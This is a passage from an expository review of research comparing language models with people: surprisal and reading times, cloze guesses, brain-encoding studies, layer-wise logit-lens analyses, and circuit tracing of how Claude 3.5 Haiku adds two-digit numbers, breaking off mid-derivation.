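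The study tested eight language models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, against two sets of reading times. One set came from 181 people reading stories at their own pace, the other from an eye-tracking study of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. Most of the models fit the reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. At that point, model size made no consistent difference. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, the fit got worse with each increase in model size.

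Oh and Schuler then trained even smaller models. The smallest also fit reading times poorly, apparently because they were too weak to learn what readers expect. When the gain in fit was plotted against perplexity, models of all sizes fell along one curve, which rose as prediction improved and then dropped. The earlier studies had covered the rising part of the curve and the later ones the falling part.

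Two billion tokens is about 1.6 billion words, so a model at the peak has still been trained on 16 times as many words as a 12-year-old has read and heard. The researchers acknowledge that the peak might move if the regressions included word frequency, which they did not. A weak model's surprisal partly reflects how common a word is, which gives it an advantage when nothing else in the regression accounts for frequency. The researchers attribute the fall after the peak to models predicting words, especially nouns and adjectives, better than readers can, which is the memory account from the previous section.

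### Do the eyes follow simple word counts?

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue instead that reading times depend largely on how common a word is and how often it follows the one or two words before it. On their account, a model learns these simple statistics early in training and more complex ones later, so its predictions come to match reading times less closely.

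Michaelov and Levy base their argument on the timing of eye movements during reading. A reader's eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare the next eye movement. They calculate that the brain starts preparing to leave a word no more than 450 milliseconds after the eyes first landed on the previous word. At that point, the previous word is still producing the N400, an electrical response 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears, which researchers associate with retrieving the word's meaning. The responses associated with fitting the word into the sentence come later. The decision to move on must therefore rest, at least some of the time, on an incomplete understanding of what came before. A prediction based on word counts requires only knowing which words came just before.

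One study first compared word counts from collections of up to trillions of tokens with eye-tracking data for 55 short passages. Overall word frequency and two-word counts correlated most strongly with reading times, and the correlation weakened as the counted sequences got longer. Using more text did not weaken the correlations for the two simplest counts, so extra data alone doesn't make a predictor less human-like.

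They then followed three families of language models through training and added data from people reading a novel. The closer a model's surprisal was to that of the simple counts, the better it matched reading times. For two-word counts and the time the eyes spend on a word before first leaving it, the correlation between a model's similarity to the counts and its match to reading times was between 0.97 and 0.99 in every family and both sets of texts.

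These figures are less decisive than they look. Successive copies of one model resemble each other, and many of its properties change together during training, so another property that changes at the same time could explain the results. The correlations with reading times also don't control for word length or frequency. Common words are usually short and quick to read, so any predictor that relies on frequency will match reading times better. At their best, the language models also matched reading times slightly better than the raw counts did. Michaelov and Levy suggest that the models may estimate rare word combinations better, or that readers also respond to related meanings.

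Evidence for the hypothesis in Chinese is mixed. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models, with 14 million to 1.4 billion weights, on 30 billion tokens and compared them with readers' eye movements on three sets of texts. The table shows the average gain for total reading time late in training.

| Text | 14M | 160M | 1.4B |
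|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models fit better on the novel. The middle-sized model fit best on the news reports, and the largest was clearly worst on the encyclopedia-style passages. On these last two sets, the models' fit and their similarity to three-word counts both fell after the best point in training, as the hypothesis predicts. But the largest model moved away from these counts equally on the novel and the news reports, and it lost only 3% of its peak gain for total reading time on the novel, compared with 24% on the news reports.

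Zhu and colleagues can't tell why the novel is different. Their counts came from Wikipedia, which may poorly reflect the language of a detective story, and they had only one work of fiction. The story form probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because English readers of a novel followed the pattern in Michaelov and Levy's data.

Word counts fail more clearly when a sentence forces readers to connect distant words. Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, had 475 people read sentences in which four words separated the subject from its verb. These are the average reading times at "leaves":

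| Beginning of the sentence | Time at the verb |
|---|---|
| The violinist leaves | 490 ms |
| The violinist in the large orchestra leaves | 512 ms |
| The violinist that followed the conductor leaves | 539 ms |
| The violinist that the conductor followed leaves | 583 ms |

The last three sentences have the same number of words before the verb, so distance alone can't explain the differences between them. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four words, which no longer include the violinist when it predicts "leaves". Its surprisal did not improve a regression on reading times at the verb. Surprisal from transformers did, and it followed the order in the table. Michaelov and Levy say that longer connections affect reading, but expect them to matter less in ordinary prose, which writers try to make easy to follow.

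### Giving models a worse memory

If models predict unlike readers because they have a good memory, limiting that memory might make their predictions more human-like. Several studies found that models fit reading times better when researchers gave them only a few recent words or increased their attention to recent words. Oh and Linzen cite these results as evidence for the memory account, but later experiments have made the results look less reliable.

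Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained small transformers whose memory faded from the start of training. They multiplied the attention paid to each earlier token by a retention factor. For a token d positions back in a context window of n tokens, the factor is 1 if d is less than E, and otherwise

B(d) = 1 − [(d − E + 1)/(n − E)]^(1/(eα))

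E is the length of a short buffer in which the model retains everything, α controls how quickly retention falls beyond that buffer, and e is 2.718. With α = 2, retention is 57% when the fraction in square brackets is 0.01 and 12% when it is 0.5.

Without the buffer, the models with fading memory predicted text slightly worse than those with perfect memory and made spelling mistakes, apparently because they were losing track of the parts of a single word. With a buffer of 10 tokens, and after training on 100 million words, they had a loss 0.021 lower than otherwise identical models with perfect memory and were 2.3 percentage points better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The difference in loss was only about as large as the difference between two training runs with different random starting weights, but it was consistent between runs with the same starting weights.

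Fading memory, a limit modelled on human memory, made the same models better at language but worse at predicting reading times. On the self-paced stories, it reduced the gain by 98 after training on 100 million words and by 176 after training on 10 million. On eye-tracking data, it reduced the gain by about 17 or 18.

Too much training text probably doesn't explain this drop, since the models had seen no more than a child might. Memorising rare words doesn't seem to explain it either. The fit got worse mostly on rare words, but a model that had memorised them should make them look too easy, and Thamma and Heilbron found no sign of that. They suggest earlier studies had better results partly because of how those studies applied the limits. One study added its limit to a model that was already trained and tuned it to match the reading times. Another used a bias that differed between attention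 heads and reached much further back than human short-term memory.

Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of memory limit on six sets of English reading times in *Beyond Static and Linear*. They trained models of two sizes on three collections of text. Some limits depended only on distance, such as a penalty that grows with each intervening word or a window of two, three or five tokens per layer. Others depended on the intervening words themselves. In one of these, the model learns a factor between 0 and 1 for every token and multiplies attention to all earlier tokens by that factor before rescaling, so one important word can remove most of the attention to the words before it.

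None of the limits significantly improved on an ordinary transformer. Limits that depended on the content of the words ranked first in five of the six combinations of size and training text, but their lead was small enough to be due to chance. The short windows made the fit significantly worse in every combination.

That last result is at most weak evidence against the hypothesis about simple word counts. The models were tiny, with two or four layers, and among them better prediction still went with a better fit. They were on the rising part of Oh and Schuler's curve, where anything that damages prediction is likely to damage the fit too. Bu and colleagues also included word frequency in the baseline regression, so reproducing it could not raise a model's score. The experiment doesn't show whether a worse memory would improve the fit of a large model on the falling part of the curve.

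### Sentences that lead readers astray

Garden-path sentences are a stricter test of surprisal theory, because researchers can compare the same word in two nearly identical sentences. Consider these two, from Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*:

- The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef.
- The girl who was fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef.

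In the first sentence, readers assume that the girl is feeding a lamb. At "was", they have to work out that someone served lamb to the girl. In the second sentence, "who was" prevents the mistake. Huang and colleagues found that people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the two words after it in sentences like the first.

GPT-2 also assigns higher surprisal to the first kind, by about four bits. At two milliseconds per bit, that predicts a delay of eight milliseconds, which is nearly 40 times too small. For surprisal to explain the full 300 milliseconds at this rate, the difference would have to be 150 bits, which means the three words would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the first sentence than in the second.

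One possible explanation is that a language model keeps several readings of the sentence open, while a person commits to one. A word's overall probability is the average of its probabilities under each reading, weighted by how likely the reading is. In an invented example, the reading in which the girl feeds the lamb has a probability of 0.95 and gives "was" a probability of 0.001. The other reading has a probability of 0.05 and gives "was" 0.2. A predictor that keeps both gives "was" a probability of

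0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.011

which is a surprisal of 6.5 bits. A predictor that has dropped the second reading gives it 0.001, or 10 bits. Losing the correct reading makes "was" more surprising, but the extra 3.5 bits would add only seven milliseconds.

An ordinary transformer doesn't list its interpretations of a sentence, so researchers can't directly limit how many it considers. Timkey and colleagues instead used a type of network that predicts words together with an explicit grammatical analysis of the sentence. They varied how many analyses it could keep, from one to 1,000, and compared the results with reading times from 2,000 people on three kinds of garden-path sentence.

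Keeping fewer analyses increased the predicted delay, which was usually largest when the network kept two to ten. When it kept only one, the analysis was so poor that the network predicted difficulty for both versions of the sentence. But every predicted delay was far too short, even when the researchers removed all the correct analyses and left only the mistaken reading. The network also fit reading times on ordinary sentences better when it kept more analyses. If people had a fixed limit of a few analyses, the same low number should work best for both kinds of sentence.

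The researchers conclude that readers probably do something extra when their first interpretation of a sentence fails, such as going back to repair it. An earlier eye-tracking study by Timkey and others supports this. Surprisal could account for the delay when readers continued past the critical word, but it greatly underpredicted how often they went back from that word to reread, a step with no equivalent in a base model.

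Models also underpredict the slowdown in the violinist sentences, which have no misleading grammar. People took 93 milliseconds longer at the verb after "that the conductor followed" than when the verb came straight after "violinist". Nusbaumer and colleagues converted the surprisal of four models into milliseconds using a separate set of stories, and the largest slowdown predicted was two milliseconds. Surprisal from larger models did not explain reading times at the verb any better. The researchers attribute the unexplained time to holding the subject in memory and connecting it to the verb. But people read the verb slightly faster when a second clause of the same kind separated it from the subject, which is a problem for that account.

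### What guesses and reading times measure

Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found that GPT-2's surprisal predicted reading times better than cloze answers did on all four of their eye-tracking measures, even though cloze answers come from people. There was no significant difference on two self-paced reading measures.

Much of GPT-2's advantage in predicting reading times comes from the small number of people in cloze studies, which had about 40 to 90 answers per word. If one person in 100 would give one word and one in 10,000 would give another, 40 people will probably give neither, and both words will get the same score. GPT-2 gives them different probabilities. To remove this advantage, Nair and Oh drew as many random words from GPT-2 as there were human answers and used the counts instead of GPT-2's probabilities. GPT-2 then no longer predicted reading times better than people's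 answers did, and on one set of texts it did worse.

Two other changes also hurt GPT-2's fit. One removed its ability to tell rare words apart. The other grouped tokens by meaning, such as "couch" with "sofa", and gave each token the total probability of its group. The main analysis divided a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens into only 80 groups, so the average group had over 600 members, most of which can't have been close in meaning. The worse fit is therefore only weak evidence that readers distinguish between near-synonyms.

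Collecting more answers would not fix every problem with the cloze task, because people have time to think and each person gives only one word. Suppose every reader thinks "hive" has a 50% chance of coming next and "swarm" 30%. If they all name the word they think most likely, the cloze probability of "hive" will be 100%. A model that assigned the same probabilities as these readers would then appear to give "hive" far too little probability. This could partly explain why Pythia gives popular answers low probabilities.

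It would also explain why the two tests seem to require opposite corrections. To match cloze answers, Pythia would need to concentrate more probability on its top choices. Oh and Linzen suspect that models already put too much probability on single words compared with readers, who also find it easier to read words related to the one they expect. They suggest raising the temperature to spread out the probability, which has improved the fit to human data. Both corrections could be right if people hold broad expectations while reading but name only the strongest one when they have to choose.

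Reading times come from people reading normally, so they are a better guide to quick, automatic prediction. But they test two assumptions at once, that the model expects what readers expect and that surprisal is what slows readers down. The garden-path results cast doubt on the second assumption, so a poor fit doesn't prove that a model's expectations differ from a person's. Also, if Michaelov and Levy are right about timing, the eyes often move on before the brain has made full use of the sentence. A large model could then predict eye movements poorly and still match what readers expect a moment later.

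Jacobs and Grobol likewise suggest that cloze answers draw more on meaning and distant context than reading does. Nair and Oh recommend giving people a time limit in the cloze task to test whether quick guesses match reading times more closely. Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen found that better language models are better at predicting the N400, a signal in brain recordings, even though they aren't better at predicting reading times. All these comparisons use a model's final output, and predictions taken from its middle layers can give different results.

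## Whether internal activations match brain activity

The vectors inside a language model can predict some of the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. In 2021 and 2022, researchers took this as evidence that brains and models process language in similar ways. Critics have since reproduced much of the match with simple variables such as sentence length. The match also stops improving early in training, while the models keep getting better at predicting text.

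### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations, the numbers in the vectors its layers produce. For example, a woman might read 400 sentences in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers would then give a language model the same sentences in the same order and save one layer's vector for each sentence.

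For each voxel, they look for weights that turn the model's vector into the woman's activity. If yₛ is the activity after sentence s and xₛ is the model's vector, ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ (yₛ − w·xₛ)² + λ|w|²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a vector of more than a thousand numbers could otherwise fit the noise in a few hundred sentences. The researchers fit the weights on most of the sentences, then predict activity for the rest. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual activity on these held-out sentences.

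Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) estimates the highest achievable correlation, called the noise ceiling, by predicting each person's brain activity from other people's and extrapolating to an infinite number of other people. If the ceiling is 0.40 and the model reaches 0.32, its normalised score is 0.32/0.40, or 0.80.

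A high score shows that the model's vectors contain information that the brain signal also carries, but not that the model and the brain follow the same steps, because the regression can recombine the model's numbers in any way that fits. Suppose Ann adds 38 and 47 by carrying, Ben does it by rounding 38 up to 40, and a voxel in Ann's brain is more active when the sum is larger. Ben's working contains both numbers, so a regression on it can predict the voxel's activity even though he never carries. A regression on the two numbers alone would predict it just as well.

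### The case for a match

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, scored highest. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reports that on one set it accounted for 100% of the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, as the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes. Schrimpf and colleagues inferred that the brain may also be optimising for next-word prediction.

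Goldstein and colleagues looked for signs of prediction in the timing of brain activity. Besides running the word-guessing experiment, they recorded from 1,339 electrodes on or in the brains of nine epilepsy patients, who listened to the same podcast without instructions to predict anything. This method, electrocorticography (ECoG), tracks brain activity on a much finer timescale than fMRI.

The researchers began with GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context. These vectors predicted activity at 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere. The fit was best 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but it was above chance as early as 800 milliseconds before. When GPT-2's top guess was wrong, activity before the word fit the guess, and activity afterwards fit the word the patients heard. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher for words to which GPT-2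 had assigned a lower probability.

GPT-2's vectors, which depend on context, predicted activity at 208 electrodes, including 71 where GloVe had failed. To check that context was responsible, the researchers averaged GPT-2's vectors over all occurrences of each word, and the fit dropped to GloVe's level. The fit also dropped substantially when they swapped the vectors of different occurrences of the same word.

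Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and models share three principles: both predict the next word, compare the prediction with the word that arrives, and represent words in context. But they say the internal mechanisms differ, so their claim is much closer to a match in representations than a match in algorithms.

The early signal is the most disputed result. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) concludes that this signal does not show that the brain activates words in advance, because words in a story depend on one another. In the podcast, a man throws down cookies to entice some monkeys, so the vector for "monkeys" may predict activity that is a response to "cookies". Goldstein and colleagues still found the early signal with random word vectors and after removing repeated word pairs. They also found that the next word's vector improved the fit beyond what the previous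 word's vector achieved. However, these controls mainly deal with neighbouring words, and a word can depend on much earlier ones. The result for wrong guesses has a similar weakness, because GPT-2 computes its guess from the words the patients have just heard.

### Useful features or shared computation

Even if the match is real, it may not come from prediction. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, propose that good predictors fit brain data because they have learned features useful for many language tasks. To predict text well, a model has to keep track of the topic, who did what, and whether a word is a noun or a verb. A brain needs the same information to understand a sentence. Models that predict better would then fit brain data better even if the brain does not predict the next word.

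Comparisons between layers support this account. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) found that the middle layers of language models predicted fMRI activity best. If the match came from predicting the next word, the last layers should match best, since their vectors are closest to the model's prediction.

Feghhi and colleagues examined how much of GPT2-XL's score simpler information could reproduce, using the same three sets of recordings as Schrimpf and colleagues. In the main set, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner recorded one image per sentence. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Because brain activity changes slowly, images recorded close together are similar whatever the sentences are about.

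With the random split, a predictor with no information about the words beat GPT2-XL. It encoded only which passage each brain image came from and how close together the images in a passage were. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. With whole passages held out instead, GPT2-XL explained only 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in the average voxel, and its middle layers did best instead of its first and last ones.

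They then added simple features one group at a time to see how much of the remaining score each could explain. If R² is the share of variance that a predictor explains on held-out text, the simple features account for this share of the model's score:

1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple features)/R² of the model

Suppose GPT2-XL explains 3.0% of the variance, the simple features explain 2.5%, and the two together explain 3.2%. GPT2-XL adds 0.7 points, so the simple features account for 1 − 0.7/3.0, or 77%, of its score. The real results were:

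| Features included | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The first two rows involve almost no processing of words in context, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device. The only exception is that the researchers replaced pronouns with the nouns they referred to, but skipping this step made little difference. They also chose GPT2-XL's best layer by its score on the test data. This favours GPT2-XL, so its advantage over the simple features may be even smaller than the table suggests.

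The other two sets of recordings offered less support for a deep match. On ECoG recordings of people reading isolated sentences, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 81.6% of GPT2-XL's score. On fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

Sentence length and position also explain why Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that untrained models, with random weights, predicted brain activity well. That finding had led to speculation that the transformer design is itself brain-like. In the passage data, Feghhi and colleagues found that length and position accounted for at least 98% of the score of an untrained GPT2-XL. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that across five sets of recordings, their untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones, which they attribute to the way the transformer design combines information across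 words. They also found that adding position information to the token vectors raised the score, as one would expect if part of the match comes from position.

The match still has some value, because word meanings are a large part of language and the static vectors contain information about them. But these recordings provide little evidence that GPT2-XL combines words the way the brain does. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between GPT2-XL and simple features could be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

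The podcast results are better evidence that context matters, because scrambling the contexts reduced the fit. Even so, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) gives reason for caution. It covers three sets of recordings, including ECoG from podcast listeners. Language-model features often predicted brain activity, but only 67 of 432 results survived comparison with matched controls. In all three sets, the average gain per participant over a baseline of nuisance variables was close to zero.

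One experiment suggests that the features behind the match help models perform linguistic tasks. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to lose their fit to brain recordings while keeping their ability to model text. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than models whose training preserved the fit, which is evidence that the fit is not just a product of noise. Antonello and Huth's account also predicts this result, since removing widely useful features should harm a model's performance on many tasks.

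Researchers have no agreed test for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation, according to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026). In vision, they could compare a network's layers with a known sequence of brain regions, but the stages of language processing are much less clear. Timing might help. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* links the order of a model's layers to the order of brain responses. This is closer to evidence of shared processing steps, but any system that builds up the meaning of a sentence from its words would probably process simple features before complex ones, whatever algorithm it used. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) is more sceptical of such hierarchies.

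### Brain fit after models overtake people

If brains and models matched because both predict words, the match might weaken once the models predicted much better than people. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for this weakening in eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They tested 34 saved copies of each model, from before training to about 300 billion tokens, on five sets of recordings from the language network. This network consists of the brain areas, mainly on the left side, that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

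Larger models have longer vectors, which give the regression more numbers to work with. To compare models fairly, the researchers used the brain scientists' test to find the 128 numbers in each model that responded most selectively to sentences, and gave the regression only those.

The models' fit to brain activity stayed near its untrained level for the first 128 million tokens of training. It then rose sharply, peaked between two and eight billion tokens, and levelled off or declined. Until about two billion tokens, models with a lower loss also fit brain activity better, but this relationship faded later in training. In the larger models, the copies that fit brain activity better late in training tended to fit reading times worse.

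Brain fit rose along with the models' grasp of grammar, which was nearly complete by about four billion tokens. World knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after, with little effect on brain fit. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly encodes the structure of language, while other brain systems handle knowledge and reasoning. This fits the evidence that much of the models' advantage comes from what they remember. Learning Carrington's name improves a model's predictions, but it may not make the model more similar to brain areas that deal mostly with grammar.

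The researchers also suggest that superhuman models rely on different mechanisms from people, but their results support this less well. They did not measure when the Pythia models overtook people at prediction, so the change at two billion tokens may be unrelated. A correlation also tends to weaken once one of the two quantities stops changing, as brain fit did. And when they followed another model, SmolLM2-360M, from 250 billion to four trillion tokens, its average brain fit stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 of the noise ceiling, so it did not become clearly less brain-like as it learned more.

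The scores behind that average vary widely between recordings. At the end of training, SmolLM2 scored 1.05 on the passages from Schrimpf's study and 0.05 on a set of spoken stories. A score above 1 is possible because the ceiling is only an estimate. The claim that models explain all the explainable activity therefore depends heavily on which recordings researchers use.

Studies also disagree about whether larger models match brain activity better. Using 128 numbers from each model, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the match got worse as models grew from one billion to 6.9 billion weights. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that it improves with size.

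### Surprisal fits brain scans worse in larger models

Most studies comparing language models with the brain predict brain activity from whole activation vectors. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) uses surprisal alone, from 17 models in three families. The data came from 78 people listening to stories and from the passages in Schrimpf's study. Because blood oxygen responds slowly, Lin and Schuler spread each word's surprisal over the following seconds before comparing it with the brain recordings for the stories. For the passages, they used the surprisal of the last word in each sentence.

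On both sets, surprisal from larger models predicted brain activity significantly worse, the same trend earlier studies had found in reading times. When the researchers averaged the recordings across people, the trend remained significant for the stories but not for the passages. Their regressions also left out word frequency, which may have favoured the smaller models, as in Oh and Schuler's study of reading times.

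Vectors and surprisal can give different results because surprisal reduces the model's computation to one number. If a large model expects "Carrington" and most readers don't, the model's surprisal is low, but the readers' brains may respond strongly to the unfamiliar name. The model's vector can still encode that the word is a rare surname, and a regression can use that to predict the response. A model can therefore represent a text much as people do while having quite different expectations.

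### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its last layer's vector by a matrix and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same final steps to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between:

p = softmax(LayerNorm(h) W)

Here h is the earlier layer's vector, LayerNorm rescales it as the model would at the end, and W is the output matrix. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

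In an invented example with a two-word vocabulary, a middle layer gives "hive" a score of 2 and "the" a score of 3. The probability of "hive" is e²/(e² + e³), or 0.27, and its surprisal is 1.31. By the last layer the scores are 5 and 2, so the probability rises to 0.95 and the surprisal falls to 0.05. Researchers can therefore compare a reader's behaviour with two different surprisals from the same model.

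Early layers may store information in a different form from the last layer, which makes the logit lens unreliable there. The tuned lens corrects for this by first applying an extra linear transformation. Researchers train a separate transformation for each layer, without human data, to bring that layer's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, applied both lenses to models with up to 66 billion weights. They compared each layer's surprisal with reading times, the N400 brain response, and results from the Maze task, in which people choose between the true next word and an implausible one. This table shows the average gain in log-likelihood with the logit lens, in thousandths. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

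| Human data | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking, newspaper text | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading, stories | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, same stories | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, one set of sentences | 0.9 | 9.9 | 27.7 |

The early and middle layers matched the quick measures best, and the late layers matched the slower ones. When each model's best layer was used, larger models fit most of the data as well as small ones or better. Their usual disadvantage remained for the Maze task on the stories and for several of the 13 languages in the eye-tracking data.

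Kuribayashi and colleagues describe this as smaller, more human-like models nested inside the large ones. A more modest explanation is that the early layers make simple predictions, which later layers improve. The team found that surprisal from the early layers was closest to that of a model that counts pairs of words. This fits Michaelov and Levy's hypothesis that readers' eyes respond largely to simple word statistics. A match with an early layer may therefore be better evidence that eye movements reflect little context than that the rest of the model is human-like.

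The self-paced reading results warrant some caution. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) reports that these reading times, which many studies have used, were misaligned with the text by one word until a correction in May 2025. Kuribayashi's paper first appeared three months before the correction and the AlKhamissi paper two months before, so both probably used the faulty version at first. Oh and Schuler's 2023 study of training length is also affected. The eye-tracking results on newspaper text come from other data and show a similar, though weaker, pattern.

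### Does choosing the best layer inflate the match?

Kuribayashi and colleagues picked each model's best layer using the same human data on which they reported its score. This can make a model look better than it is, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. The bias is worse for large models because they have more layers. If every layer were equally good and the errors were independent, the best of 12 layers would score about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 64 about 2.3. The bias should be smaller than this because neighbouring layers give similar predictions, but scores would still rise somewhat with model size even if large models were no more human-like.

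The researchers checked whether their result depended on a few layers that scored well by chance. For models with at least a billion weights, they counted the inner layers that beat the best last-layer score of any model in the same family. With the logit lens, the share was typically around 80%, which luck in choosing a single layer can't explain. But the share varied a good deal, and on the newspaper text, no inner layer of the billion-weight Pythia model beat that last-layer score. With the tuned lens, the share was below half for several models.

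The averages in the table also don't depend on choosing a best layer, and they show a large advantage for early layers on quick measures. So the last layer is often the wrong place to look for a match with reading times. The claim that larger models fit better at their best layer is less certain. A better test would be to choose the layer using half of the human data and score it on the other half, or to compare all models at the same relative depth.

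Choosing a different layer for each kind of data also gives researchers more freedom in how they fit the data. A consistent link between quick responses and early layers would limit that freedom, but the link has exceptions. In one of the N400 datasets, for example, the first fifth of layers fit best with both lenses. Kuribayashi and colleagues also could not confirm the link for a wider range of measures, such as the time readers spend on a word when they return to it. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) likewise treats the best depth as possibly varying with the human measure.

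Using predictions from inner layers doesn't remove every mismatch between models and people, either. In *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), language models did not show a reversal effect that people show in how strongly they expect words in different contexts. Reading the models' predictions layer by layer, with both lenses, did not reveal the effect.

### Similar guesses by different routes

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used the logit lens to compare each layer's predictions with people's answers in the cloze task, on the same unfinished sentences that Jacobs and Grobol used. They tested GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. In all three models, the match generally improved from layer to layer and was best at the last layer, with the highest correlation, 0.45, in Pythia. People have time to think in this task, so the result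 fits the idea that slower responses match later layers.

The correlation between GPT-2's and Pythia's probabilities was 0.92 at the last layer. But the probability of the words people chose rose gradually across Pythia's layers, while in GPT-2 it changed sharply at the last step.

The researchers also counted how many of each layer's ten most likely tokens were real words. For one test sentence about Easter Island's ecosystem, an early layer of Pythia predicted mostly strings of brackets and other symbols, while GPT-2's first layer predicted common words such as "the" and "a". In general, Pythia's predictions became more word-like with depth, and GPT-2's were fairly word-like almost throughout. RoBERTa's predictions started as words, turned into fragments and punctuation in the middle layers, and became words again.

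Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that the three models reach similar predictions by very different computations. If two transformers trained to predict the next token differ this much in how they compute, their similar fit to human answers is weak evidence that either one works as people do.

Some of the difference may come from the lens, though. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores, while Pythia uses two separate matrices. Pythia's early vectors can therefore look like nonsense through the output matrix even if they contain much the same information as GPT-2's. The tuned lens would reduce this problem, but the researchers used only the logit lens. Neither lens shows whether later layers use the prediction it decodes from an earlier layer. Researchers can test that by changing the activations.

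## What traced circuits show about the steps models take

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers by a method that schools don't teach, but some of its other computations follow steps that a person might describe. Researchers learned this by tracing circuits, which are sets of components in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. A circuit shows some of the steps a model takes, which guesses and brain recordings don't, so it is the most direct evidence on whether a model and a person use the same algorithm.

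### Tracing and testing a circuit

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. So in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward parts. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. The network for Haiku had 30 million features, and about 235 were active on an average token. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection. They then dropped the features and connections that mattered least and grouped features with similar meanings by hand. This produced a graph of the steps from the prompt to the output.

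The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features inside the original model, for example by setting them to the negative of their usual activation. If the output and the later features change as the graph predicts, the original model probably takes the steps the graph shows.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

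*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two main paths that Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which works like an entry in an addition table and leads to features for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gives the right answer without carrying as long as the estimate is within four of the true sum.

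Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing parts of each. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the last-digit path shut down, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if Haiku had added the 9 to itself. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path.

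The model needs something like an addition table for a mathematical reason. The input to a feature is roughly a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, g(a) + h(b), and the feature is active only when the total is above a threshold, which we can set to zero. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. We know that

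[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

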